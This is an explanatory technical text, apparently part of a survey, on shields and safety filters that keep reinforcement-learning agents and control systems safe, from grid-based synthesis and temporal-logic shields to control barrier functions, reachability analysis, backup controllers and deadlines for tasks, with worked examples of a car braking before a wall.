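Sometimes a grid fails because its cells don't line up with the system's motion. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a point that moves in a circle around a round obstacle centred on the origin. Its distance from the origin stays constant, so any state outside the obstacle is safe.

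On a square grid with 16 cells, the algorithm finds no safe cells. The four cells in the middle overlap the obstacle, so they are unsafe. Each neighbouring cell contains some state that moves into one of them, so the algorithm marks it unsafe too, and this continues until no safe cells remain. A finer grid might help. Describing each state by its angle and its distance from the centre also works, because the distance never changes, so no safe cell in these coordinates leads to an unsafe one.

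For the bouncing ball, the useful quantity is mechanical energy, which changes only when the ball bounces or the player hits it. *Uppaal Coshy* needed 1,430,000 cells and 218 seconds to compute a shield using height and velocity as coordinates, but 1,300 cells and 5 seconds using energy and velocity.

The tool can also shrink a finished shield by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. This reduced the first shield to 2,972 regions and the second to 79. But merging happens after synthesis, so the tool still has to solve the game on the full grid. Better coordinates reduce that work, but someone has to find them.

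### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

A car that stops before the wall can still injure its passengers by braking too hard. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build shields that also limit the derivatives of position: speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and so on. They work with a finite grid of positions and compute derivatives as differences between successive positions. With a time step of 1 and positions s₁, s₂, …, the first three at time t are

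- speed = sₜ − sₜ₋₁
- acceleration = sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂
- jerk = sₜ − 3sₜ₋₁ + 3sₜ₋₂ − sₜ₋₃

A limit on the k-th derivative, called a property of order k, involves k + 1 successive positions. The shield needs to store only k of them, including the current one, because the action it is checking determines the possible next positions.

The discrete car shows why the memory is necessary. Suppose acceleration may change by at most 1 per step, which is a limit on jerk and therefore of order 3. Compare two cars that are both 3 cells from the wall and moving at speed 2:

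| Last three distances | Last change in speed | Can the car brake now? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3 | 0 | yes | It stops at d = 2. |
| 6, 5, 3 | +1 | no, it has to hold its speed first | It hits the wall. |

Both cars have the same last two distances, so a shield that stored only two positions couldn't tell the cars apart. Cano and colleagues prove that for every order k ≥ 2, some system needs all k positions. In their proof, the environment shows the agent one bit, which the agent has to repeat after passing through a corridor of k − 1 identical cells. A shield with a shorter memory no longer has the bit by then.

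The number of possible histories grows exponentially with k. To limit the work, the program can solve the constraints in order. It first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then considers only speeds that lead to those positions, then only accelerations that lead to those speeds, and so on. This produces the same maximally permissive shield as solving them all at once.

Cano and colleagues compared three versions on a laptop with a 60-second time limit. The baseline stores k + 1 positions, the direct method stores k, and the iterative method also solves the constraints in order. The model is a car that moves on a two-dimensional grid, and its movements can be off by one cell in each direction.

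| Grid | Highest derivative limited | Baseline | Direct | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 3rd | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
| 20 × 20, tighter limits on higher derivatives | 5th | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 20 × 20, looser limits on higher derivatives | 5th | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s |
| 470 × 120 | 4th | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 540 × 120, tight limits | 4th | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s |
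| 540 × 120, looser limits | 4th | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s |

Storing one position fewer made a large difference. Solving in order helps when the lower derivatives rule out many histories. On the 470 × 120 grid, the lower derivatives removed about 90% of the candidates, and peak memory fell from about 2.5 gigabytes to 1, but in the last row they removed none. In simulations, shields that limited more derivatives kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, and the car took longer to finish its runs.

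### Temporal logic with numbers

Ordinary LTL only has propositions that are true or false, so a designer has to convert numerical rules into propositions by hand. LTL modulo theories allows comparisons between numbers wherever LTL has propositions. The "theory" specifies the kind of numbers and the operations the formula may use, such as addition of integers. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build shields for such formulas without dividing the numbers into a grid.

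In their main example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the agent responds with an integer y. The specification is

G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)).

An agent can satisfy it by always answering 10. The method takes four steps to build a shield that leaves other agents more freedom.

The first step is to replace each comparison in the formula (x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x) with a proposition. This gives an ordinary LTL formula, but the propositions aren't independent. For example, if x and y are integers, all three can't be true at once.

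**2. Work out which combinations the agent can bring about.** A solver for the theory groups the inputs by the options they leave open. Here, infinitely many values of x fall into just three groups:

| Input | y > 9, y ≤ x | y > 9, y > x | y ≤ 9, y ≤ x | y ≤ 9, y > x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x = 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| x ≥ 10 | yes | yes | yes | no |

**3. Solving the finite game.** In each round, the environment picks a row and the agent picks a column that is open in that row. The agent can win exactly when it can satisfy the original specification, so standard synthesis programs can solve the original problem by solving this game.

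**4. Translate back at runtime.** The shield finds the row for x and the column for the agent's y. If the winning region allows that column, y passes. Otherwise, the shield selects an allowed column and uses the solver to find a number that fits it.

Suppose x was 5 at the previous step and is 10 now. The first rule requires y > 9 and the second requires y ≤ 10. If the agent proposes 11, the shield rejects the column "y > 9, y > x" and selects "y > 9, y ≤ x", which only the integer 10 satisfies.

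The method works only for theories in which an algorithm can answer the questions in the second step, but these include nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers. The designer can also make synthesis faster by accepting a stricter shield. The row x ≤ 8 leaves the agent more options than the row x = 9, so a shield that treats all values below 10 like 9 is still correct. But if x = 0 and the agent proposes 2, this shield may reject the proposal unnecessarily.

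Another shortcut is to compute a single winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. The shield then overrides any output that falls in a different column from the strategy's choice. The agent can still choose any number in that column, whereas with ordinary LTL such a shield would dictate every output.

The solver can also perform projection by looking for the safe value closest to the agent's. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that, for integers, a closest value always exists if there is any safe value. For real numbers, there may be no closest value, just as the car has no largest safe acceleration, so they can only guarantee one that is at most a chosen tolerance farther away than any other safe value.

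Researchers tested a shield on agents that navigate a grid with random noise added to their positions, which makes the observations continuous. Over 100 episodes each, ten trained agents collided in 1% to 6% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Their success rates stayed the same or rose slightly, but the shield increased running time by 182% to 251%. On 13 other specifications, computing a corrected output took about 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for an earlier method.

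### When no action is safe

A simpler design skips synthesis. At each step, a solver takes the current observation and the rules and searches for an action that satisfies the rules. This works until the agent reaches a state where no action satisfies them. Under the rule "don't hit the wall at the next step", the car is in such a state at d = 2 and v = 3.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for such states before the agent runs. Let φ(a, o, h) mean that action a satisfies the rules, given the observation o and the shield's record h of the past. Their shields must satisfy

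for every o and every h, there is an action a such that φ(a, o, h).

They call a shield with this property a proper shield. The check builds on the same work as the shields for LTL modulo theories. The natural way to describe movement is "the position is the previous position plus the previous action", but the check may never finish on formulas that refer to earlier values in this way.

Their solution is to predict instead of looking back. If the robot's movement is known and deterministic, the rule can be rewritten to include the fact that an action leading into a region puts the robot there at the next step. With finitely many regions and a limited time span, the check always finishes. They call the formulas that allow this rewriting the anticipation fragment.

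### Testing realizable shields

In the main experiment, a robot has to reach a target without a map. It measures distances to obstacles in 23 directions with a lidar, a laser sensor. Each action consists of a rotation and a forward or backward movement. One set of rules forbids turns and movements that could cause a collision at the next step. Looking one step ahead is enough because the robot has no momentum.

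A second set of rules prevents loops. The shield stores the robot's recent positions and actions in a queue, sorts them into cells, and forbids the robot from repeating an action in the same place. If the queue is long and the actions fall into few cells, these rules can forbid every action that the collision rules allow. With a queue of 100 entries and 3 action cells, the shield ran out of actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells it never ran out in testing, but the check showed that some states still had no allowed action.

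Kim and colleagues then tested a configuration that had passed the check. The table shows success and collision rates for three of their five agents, over 500 runs each. The last is a trained agent without access to its lidar.

| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 87%, 3% | 87%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 92%, 0% |
| Partly trained | 77%, 1% | 76%, 0% | 79%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
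| Without lidar | 22%, 78% | 40%, 0% | 47%, 1% | 69%, 1% |

With only the collision rules, the agent without lidar often moved back and forth until time ran out. The loop rules helped it escape. Projection, which in this experiment picked the allowed rotation closest to the one the agent chose, helped more. The remaining collisions happened because an obstacle can fit between two lidar beams. The proof guarantees an action that satisfies the rules, but the rules only cover what the sensors detect.

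In a second experiment, four agents had to cross a map while keeping their distance from each other, and each knew the positions of all four. Without a shield, 35–49% of runs ended in a collision. With the shield, none did, and success rates rose from 53–66% to 93–97%. These agents had never learned to avoid each other, so there were many collisions for the shield to prevent.

The method isn't fast enough for guaranteed real-time use. Kim and colleagues give the optimiser a time limit and, if time runs out, use any action that satisfies the rules. The check can also be too cautious, because it rejects a shield if any state lacks a safe action, even a state the shielded agent could never reach.

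When the check fails, the designer has to change the rules. For the car, this means replacing the rule about the next position with one about braking distance, d > S(v). If this condition holds now, full braking always keeps it true at the next step, so a shield that enforces it always has an action it can allow. The states with d > S(v) form a controlled invariant set, meaning that some choice of actions can always keep the system inside it. The car's set follows from simple arithmetic, but for a drone or a robot arm, finding such a set is usually the hardest part of building the enforcer.

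## How do barrier functions, reachability analysis and backup controllers keep a continuous system safe?

Control engineers call an enforcer for a continuous system a safety filter. Most safety filters enforce one kind of specification, "stay inside this set", so they need a controlled invariant set. They differ in how they obtain the set and how early they correct the agent near its edge. A control barrier function describes the set with a formula, while Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible set on a grid. A filter with a backup controller needs no description of the whole set, because it can test a single state by simulating an emergency manoeuvre from that state.

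Let the car now move in continuous time. It is x metres from the wall and travels at v metres per second, and the agent chooses its acceleration a in m/s². Negative values mean braking, and the brakes provide at most b = 4 m/s². Braking fully from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so an emergency stop would leave a gap of

h = x − v²/(2b).

If touching the wall at zero speed counts as safe, the car can avoid a crash exactly when h ≥ 0. At 10 m/s, it needs 12.5 metres to stop.

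### Control barrier functions

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to a theorem Nagumo published in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system stays in the set h ≥ 0 exactly when h never decreases at a point where h = 0. A filter could apply this literally by leaving the car alone until h reaches 0 and then braking fully. Forbidding h to decrease anywhere would make the filter intervene earlier, but a moving car would then always have to brake fully.

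A control barrier function allows h to decrease, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative. The general definition replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.

For the car, dx/dt = −v and dv/dt = a, so dh/dt = −v − va/b. Substituting this into the condition and solving for a gives

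a ≤ b(αh/v − 1), for v > 0.

At x = 20 m and v = 10 m/s, h is 7.5 m. With α = 1/s, the acceleration limit is 4 × (0.75 − 1) = −1 m/s². If the agent requests +2 m/s², the filter applies −1 m/s² instead, and the car brakes gently well before it has to. With α = 2/s, the limit would be +2 m/s² and the filter would allow the request. A small α therefore produces early, gentle corrections, while a large α lets the agent get closer to the edge of the safe set before the filter intervenes.

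The distance x alone wouldn't work as a barrier function here. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain a, so the condition would put no limit on the agent's action. Including the stopping distance solves this problem.

For a general system with state z and input u, suppose the model has the form dz/dt = f(z) + g(z)u. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − û‖² over u, subject to ∇h(z)·(f(z) + g(z)u) ≥ −αh(z),

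where û is the agent's input and ∇h is the gradient of h. The constraint is linear in u, so this is a small quadratic program. With one constraint and no limits on u, the projection formula for a single inequality solves it directly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

Ames and colleagues state as a theorem that any controller satisfying the condition keeps the system in the set, provided the controller's output doesn't change too abruptly with the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program meets this requirement. If noise pushes the system out of the set, the condition also steers it back, because −αh is then positive and h has to rise. This works only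 if the actuators are strong enough. For the moving car, a negative h would require harder braking than the car can produce.

### Finding a barrier function

The correction is quick to compute, but finding a suitable h can be difficult. In every state of the set, at least one available input has to satisfy the condition. The car's h meets this requirement because full braking makes dh/dt zero. If the designer had assumed brakes of 6 m/s² and used h = x − v²/12, the condition at h = 0 would require a ≤ −6, which the real brakes can't provide.

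Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, list further drawbacks of barrier functions. They are hard to find when obstacles move, they often exclude many safe states, and the optimisation usually becomes non-convex if the input doesn't enter the model linearly.

Restricting h to a simple shape makes the search easier but can exclude more states. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Cheng and co-authors that uses only affine functions, which are linear apart from a constant, and call the results overly conservative. In the car example, the least restrictive affine barrier function for speeds up to 10 m/s is h = x − 2.5v, which requires a gap of 25 metres at 10 m/s, twice the stopping distance.

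A filter can also stop the agent from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) concerns resting points that the filter creates. For example, if a robot's goal lies behind a long straight wall and the agent always heads directly for the goal, the filter removes the part of its velocity that points into the wall. The robot slides safely along the wall to the point nearest the goal and stays there.

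### Safety between control steps

*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the barrier condition assumes the filter computes and applies inputs continuously. A computer instead calculates an input at fixed intervals and holds it constant until the next one.

Suppose the car is at x = 15 m and v = 10 m/s, and α is 10/s. Then h is 2.5 m and the acceleration limit is +6 m/s², so the filter allows a requested acceleration of +2 m/s². A continuously running filter would start reducing the acceleration after about 0.07 seconds. But if the filter holds the input for 0.5 seconds, the car reaches 11 m/s and is 9.75 m from the wall. It needs 15.1 m to stop, so it cannot avoid a crash.

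Lowering α to 1/s would require braking of at least 3 m/s² in this state, but a small α doesn't fix the problem in general. When the car is at rest, dh/dt is zero whatever acceleration the agent chooses, so the filter allows any acceleration. If the wall is 0.1 metres away, accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second drives the car into it.

The filter can instead predict h at the end of the interval and require it to be non-negative. At x = 15 m and v = 10 m/s, this means braking by at least 1.9 m/s². Checking only the end of the interval is enough for this car because h can't rise while the car moves forward, so it can't become negative and then recover before the check. In some systems it can, and *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) warns that discrete-time designs guarantee safety only at the moments when the controller updates.

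*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) closes this gap by adding a margin δ to the condition:

h(end of interval) − h(now) ≥ −γ(h(now)) + δ,

where γ plays the role of α. The required margin grows in proportion to the length of the interval. If δ is large enough, the guarantee covers all times, but the filter has to intervene earlier.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

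Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the controlled invariant set, so a designer doesn't have to guess it. It treats safety as a continuous-time game between the controller and a disturbance, such as wind or model error. Let l(z) be a function that is non-negative exactly in the states z that the specification permits. For the car, l = x. The value function V(z) is the lowest value that l ever takes, starting from z, when the controller acts to keep l high and the disturbance acts to make it low.

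The system can stay safe from a state z exactly when V(z) ≥ 0. For the car without disturbances, the lowest future distance under full braking is x − v²/8, so V equals the barrier function h. If a fault could reduce the braking by up to 1 m/s², V would be x − v²/6. At x = 15 m and v = 10 m/s, V would be negative, so this state, which is safe with perfect brakes, would no longer be safe.

A program finds V by working backwards from a final time T. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, use the equation

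min{ l(z) − V(z, t), ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ min_d ∇V·f(z, u, d) } = 0, with V(z, T) = l(z),

where d is the disturbance. The first term prevents V from exceeding the current margin, since the lowest future value can't be higher than the present one. The second describes how V changes when both players make their best moves. As T grows, V settles to a function that no longer depends on time inside the safe set. The procedure is the continuous counterpart of solving a safety game backwards.

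The resulting filter, the **least restrictive controller**, has two rules:

- If V(z) > 0, apply the agent's action.
- Otherwise, apply the action that raises V the most under the worst disturbance.

With perfect brakes, x = 20 m and v = 10 m/s, this filter lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.48 seconds. The car is then 15 m from the wall at nearly 11 m/s and must brake fully until it stops. The filter uses the whole safe set, but its corrections can be abrupt. Replacing the agent's action with the nearest safe one at the edge of the set would also preserve the guarantee. Fisac and colleagues prefer the strongest correction because it leaves more room for errors in the model.

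The safe set is the largest that the model and the disturbance bound permit, so any conservatism comes only from the model, the bound and the numerical approximation. The program solves the equation on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Fisac and colleagues note that larger problems become manageable when a system splits into smaller, loosely connected parts. After the computation, the filter only has to look up V and the safe action in a table.

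Researchers have also extended value functions beyond keeping a system within a set of states. In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, for example, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) build filters for specifications that include tasks the system has to complete.

### Checking the disturbance bound during flight

A wide disturbance bound shrinks the safe set, while a narrow one may not cover the actual disturbances. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the disturbance from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty. They use the 95% confidence interval in each state as the bound and recompute V as more data arrive.

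Recomputing V takes seconds or longer, so the filter also checks the current bound against new measurements. If the estimated probability that the bound holds in the current state falls below a threshold, the filter applies the safe action even though V is still positive. It returns control to the agent when that probability recovers.

Intervening early works because every set of the form V ≥ c, with c ≥ 0, is also controlled invariant. If the model is wrong near the edge of the safe set, the drone can still stay inside a smaller set, provided the bound holds along the smaller set's edge. Checking a whole edge takes a lot of computation, so in the experiments the filter checked only the current state, which doesn't guarantee safety forever.

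The experiments used small four-rotor drones that learned to follow a changing target height. The model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed. In one test, a drone started in mid-air with an untrained controller and immediately fell. The filter applied full thrust before the drone reached the floor, and within a minute the controller could roughly follow the target.

In another test, the drone collected 10 seconds of data and then recomputed its safe set in about 2 seconds. The new set was too permissive, but measurements soon contradicted the bound, and the filter kept the drone away from the floor until more data produced a better estimate. In the last test, the experimenters switched on a fan near the floor. The drone avoided the airflow with the online check but hit the ground several times without it.

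### Backup controllers

A backup controller is usually much simpler than the agent and has one job, such as stopping a car or levelling an aircraft. In the **simplex architecture**, it takes over when the main controller can no longer be trusted to keep the system safe. Some aircraft already have a system of this kind for automatic ground collision avoidance, which rolls the wings level and pulls up if it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground.

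The filter has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, decides this by simulation. A state is **recoverable** if the backup controller can bring the system safely from there, within N steps, into a set where it can keep the system safe forever. For a car, this set contains the states in which it is standing still in front of the wall. At every step, the filter does the following:

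1. It predicts the state that the agent's action would lead to.
2. It simulates the backup controller from that state for up to N steps.
3. If the state is recoverable, it applies the agent's action. Otherwise, it applies the backup controller's action.

Bastani proves by induction that a backup is always available. The system starts in a recoverable state, and each step from a recoverable state leads to another. If the filter accepts the agent's action, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the action, the backup controller takes the next step of a manoeuvre already known to work, so the next state is also recoverable. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent, but it assumes exact, deterministic dynamics and accurate observations.

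The work per step grows only linearly with N, and the method needs no grid because it examines only states along the simulated path. If the simulation runs out of time, the filter can treat the state as unrecoverable and use the backup. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random behaviour.

The quality of the backup controller determines how conservative the filter is. If an aircraft could avoid an obstacle by turning but its backup controller can only climb, the filter may reject safe actions. Bastani tested this on a cart that has to move while balancing a pole. One backup could only keep a nearly upright pole balanced, so the filter barely let the cart move. Adding a learned recovery policy, which first brings the pole upright, let the cart travel farther. The recovery policy needs no proof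 because the simulation checks each time whether it works.

The set of states where the backup can stay safe forever does need a proof. An upright pole falls at the slightest disturbance, so Bastani designed a feedback controller for it and used an optimisation program to verify such a region around the upright position. The verification used a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the real equations. In the tests, both versions of the filter always kept the pole within its limits. When runs were five times as long as in training, the learned policy was almost never safe without a filter but remained safe with one.

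### From switching to blending

Switching between the agent's action and full braking can make the ride uncomfortable. Suppose the filter checks the car every 0.5 seconds, and the agent always requests +2 m/s². At x = 20 m and v = 10 m/s, accelerating for one interval would leave 14.75 m, but the car would then need 15.1 m to stop, so the filter brakes fully. This shortens the stopping distance enough that the filter allows +2 m/s² at the next step, but then it has to brake fully again.

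Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid this by mixing the two inputs. Let φ(θ, z) be the state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre starting from z. Let h be the margin to the limits, and let h_b be non-negative in the states where the backup can stay safe forever. The filter simulates the manoeuvre for T seconds and computes

H(z) = min{ h_b(φ(T, z)), the lowest h(φ(θ, z)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T }.

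If H(z) ≥ 0, the manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a safe place. The filter then applies

u = (1 − λ)û + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, H(z))),

where û is the agent's input, u_b is the backup's and β sets how quickly control shifts between them. Far inside the set, λ is close to 0 and the agent is almost fully in control. At the edge, λ is 1 and only the backup acts, which keeps the system inside.

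Earlier filters of this kind used H as a barrier function, which requires computing its gradient. This means working out how small changes in the current state would affect the whole manoeuvre, which takes a lot of computation for systems with many variables. Blending needs only the value of H. However, λ is never exactly zero, so the filter slightly alters even actions that were already safe.

Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024, with a human pilot in the role of the agent. The model had eight state variables, treated the aircraft as a point mass and ignored wind. The backup maneuver was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Across five flights, the filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700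 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

The filter enforced the limit on the forces felt by the pilot less exactly. It kept its own commands between 0.2 and 4 g, which in the model is enough to keep the actual load within the same limits. In flight, the load lagged behind the commands and exceeded the limits by fractions of a g.

### Planning a new backup at every step

A **predictive safety filter** plans a new emergency manoeuvre at every step, because a fixed one may be far from the best way to stay safe. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future inputs. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced such a filter for learning agents. The filter checks whether the agent's input is safe and modifies it if necessary, using a model built from data that accounts for uncertainty.

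The filter searches for a plan, which is a sequence of inputs that starts as close as possible to the agent's choice, respects all limits and ends in a set known to be safe. The induction argument still applies because, after the system executes the first input, the rest of the plan is still a valid way to reach the safe set. The filter can therefore follow the old plan if the next optimisation fails.

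This argument relies on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small deviations can leave the system in a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. They add a second optimisation problem that permits violations but penalises them, so it always has a solution. Its solutions steer the system back to states where the original filter works.

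The table compares how several filters respond to a requested acceleration of +2 m/s² when the car is at x = 20 m and v = 10 m/s. All of them use the same safe set, h ≥ 0.

| Filter | Acceleration applied |
|---|---|
| Barrier function, α = 1/s | −1 m/s² |
| Least restrictive controller, running continuously | +2 m/s² for 0.48 s, then −4 |
| Switching to the backup, checked every 0.5 s | −4 m/s² |
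| Blending, β = 0.2 per metre | about +0.7 m/s² |
| Nearest input that keeps the car recoverable, checked every 0.5 s | about +1.7 m/s² |

### Projection with reachable sets

A filter can find the nearest safe input only if it has information about how the outcome depends on the input. Kochdumper and colleagues compute a single reachable set for all available inputs. This set contains every state the system could be in at a given time, and they represent it so that each part stays linked to the inputs that lead there.

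For the car, the states it can reach after 0.5 seconds are

x = 15 − 0.125a and v = 10 + 0.5a.

Requiring h ≥ 0 at that time gives an inequality whose only unknown is a, and solving it gives the limit of about +1.7 in the table. If the measured distance could be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, the filter would subtract 0.5 from x, and the limit would fall to about +1.4.

For more complicated systems, Kochdumper and colleagues represent reachable sets as polynomial zonotopes, shapes whose points are polynomial functions of a few parameters. Some parameters represent the inputs, and others represent uncertainty, such as noise and approximation errors. The filter enlarges each obstacle to cover the uncertainty, then computes which inputs would lead the system into the enlarged obstacle.

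Obstacles usually make the set of safe inputs non-convex. A point is outside a flat-sided obstacle when it lies beyond at least one of the sides, so the optimiser has to choose a side as well as an input. This turns the projection into a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no choices with continuous variables. In one small example, the agent's inputs were −0.35 and 1, and the nearest safe ones were −0.48 and 1.2.

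These programs can be too slow for real-time use. A faster version replaces the curved reachable sets with larger, flat-sided ones, so it may reject some safe inputs but accepts no unsafe ones. The filter can also compute reachable sets in advance. The number it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but symmetries reduce it. For example, a car moves the same way wherever it starts, so the stored sets don't have to cover different positions.

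| Test system | State variables | Planning horizon | Reachable sets computed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model racecar | 5 | 2 s | 5 |
| Automated driving | 4 | 0.8 s | 60 |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 6 | 0.5 s | 256 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 10 | 3 s | 1 |

The reachable sets cover only the planning horizon, so a plan that is safe within it could still end in a state with no safe way to continue. The filter lowers this risk by executing only the first part of each plan before making a new one. To rule it out, each plan would also have to end in a state from which the system can stay safe, such as a car at rest.

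### Proof-based monitors

Könighofer and colleagues describe justified speculative control, a method by Fulton and Platzer. The designer writes a strategy that may permit several actions in a state and formally proves that all of them are safe if the environment behaves as modeled. A runtime monitor then allows only those actions.

For the car, such a strategy could permit accelerating at a rate of up to A for the next T seconds if

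x ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv),

and otherwise require full braking. The right-hand side is the distance the car would cover by accelerating for T seconds and then stopping. With A = 2, T = 0.5 and v = 10, it is 20.4 metres, so a car 20 metres from the wall has to brake. A proof can cover all distances, speeds and braking strengths at once, and the filter only has to evaluate a formula. Most of the work falls on the person who writes the strategy and its proof.

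The monitor also compares the system's actual behavior with the model's predictions. If full braking slows the car by only 3 m/s², the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. The agent may then choose any action, including unsafe ones, which is the "speculative" part of the method. Fisac and colleagues' filter instead takes over when confidence in the model drops. Freeing the agent makes sense if it may have learned to handle conditions that the model leaves out, but nothing guarantees that it has.

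The method also works when the strategy covers only some of the environment's states. During learning, the agent takes into account its distance from the modelled states, which guides it back towards them. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely, but the proof applies only within the modelled states.

### Filters learned from data

Several methods from 2026 learn the dynamics, the safe set or the filter from data, and they differ in how much of the safety proof still holds.

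*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps the structure of model predictive shielding but learns the dynamics. Since the learned model is uncertain, the filter checks whether the backup controller would succeed with high probability. If every state passes this check and the backup controller can stay within its verified region, a theorem bounds the probability that the filtered agent becomes unsafe. If the filter runs at every step, the checks take up most of the training time.

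Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, learn the safe set from recorded transitions. From every state in such a set, some policy keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The method doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it assumes they are a linear combination of known features of the state and action. It estimates each action's risk from the data and adds a margin for statistical error.

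The proof applies to a set fixed in advance and requires separate, independently collected data for each of the N steps. In practice, the program would search for a good set and keep updating it while the agent runs, reusing the same data. Hashimoto and colleagues explain that the guarantee doesn't automatically cover this online version, which they present as a practical method inspired by the theory. A set found this way needs a separate certificate.

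In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) learn a barrier-like function. They train several neural networks to predict whether a walking robot will avoid a failure, such as a fall, over a fixed number of future time steps. A filter gives more weight to the pessimistic predictions and uses a projection formula for a single constraint to find the smallest correction that should keep the robot safe.

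In simulations of a four-legged robot, the filter reduced serious failures when the researchers added noise to the robot's actions, pushed it or changed the terrain. Predicting farther ahead helped with failures that develop over several steps, but it made the networks harder to train and sometimes too cautious. The filter can run without a model of the robot's dynamics, but its safety depends on the networks' predictions, which are not proven correct.

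## How are deadlines and tasks that must be completed enforced?

A safety filter can keep a delivery drone from crashing, but making sure the parcel arrives requires enforcing a liveness property such as F delivered, which no finite run violates. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that any intervention might come too early, because the agent might have completed the task itself a little later.

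Looking ahead doesn't solve this problem. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So et al.) gives a counterexample with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1". The specification is F(state = 1). A run scores 1 if it satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise, and the value of an action is the best score the agent can still achieve after taking it. In state 0, both actions have value 1, because the agent can always go to state 1 at the next step. An agent that always picks an action with the highest value may therefore choose "go to 0" forever.

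Discounting would break the tie, since a later reward would count for less. Instead, So and colleagues use a timer. They find the fewest steps in which the agent can achieve the best score, here one, and require it to finish within that many steps. "Go to 0" then has the value 0, and the agent goes to state 1.

### Keeping the goal within reach

The least intrusive shield for a liveness property only prevents the agent from making the goal unreachable. For example, it stops a drone from using up its battery too far from its destination. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is enough if the agent explores, for instance by taking a random action with probability ε at each step, because such an agent eventually tries every action the shield allows.

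"Eventually" can be a long time. Suppose ε is 0.1, there are four actions, and only one sequence of five actions leads to the goal. An agent that reaches the goal only by exploring succeeds with probability (0.1/4)⁵ per attempt, or about one in 100 million. The argument also fails once training ends and the agent stops exploring.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness for tasks that an agent has to repeat forever. If every action has a positive probability and the goal always stays within reach, the agent returns to the goal infinitely often with probability 1. But Anand and colleagues found that in practice it returned extremely rarely.

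### Setting a deadline

A deadline turns a task into a safety property, so an ordinary shield can enforce it. The designer adds a countdown to the state and treats running out of time before the task is complete as a violation.

Suppose the car from the earlier sections starts at rest at d = 10 on the dry road and has to reach d = 2 within six steps. The fastest safe route takes four steps, so the shield lets the car stand still for two steps. If it does, the shield determines each of the next four actions. On the slippery road, the worst case takes six steps, so the car has to start moving immediately.

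The countdown has seven possible values, so the game is about seven times as large. The designer also has to choose a suitable deadline. A three-step deadline is too short, because the starting state is then outside the winning region and no shield exists, while a 1,000-step deadline lets the car stand still for 996 steps.

### Putting a price on delay

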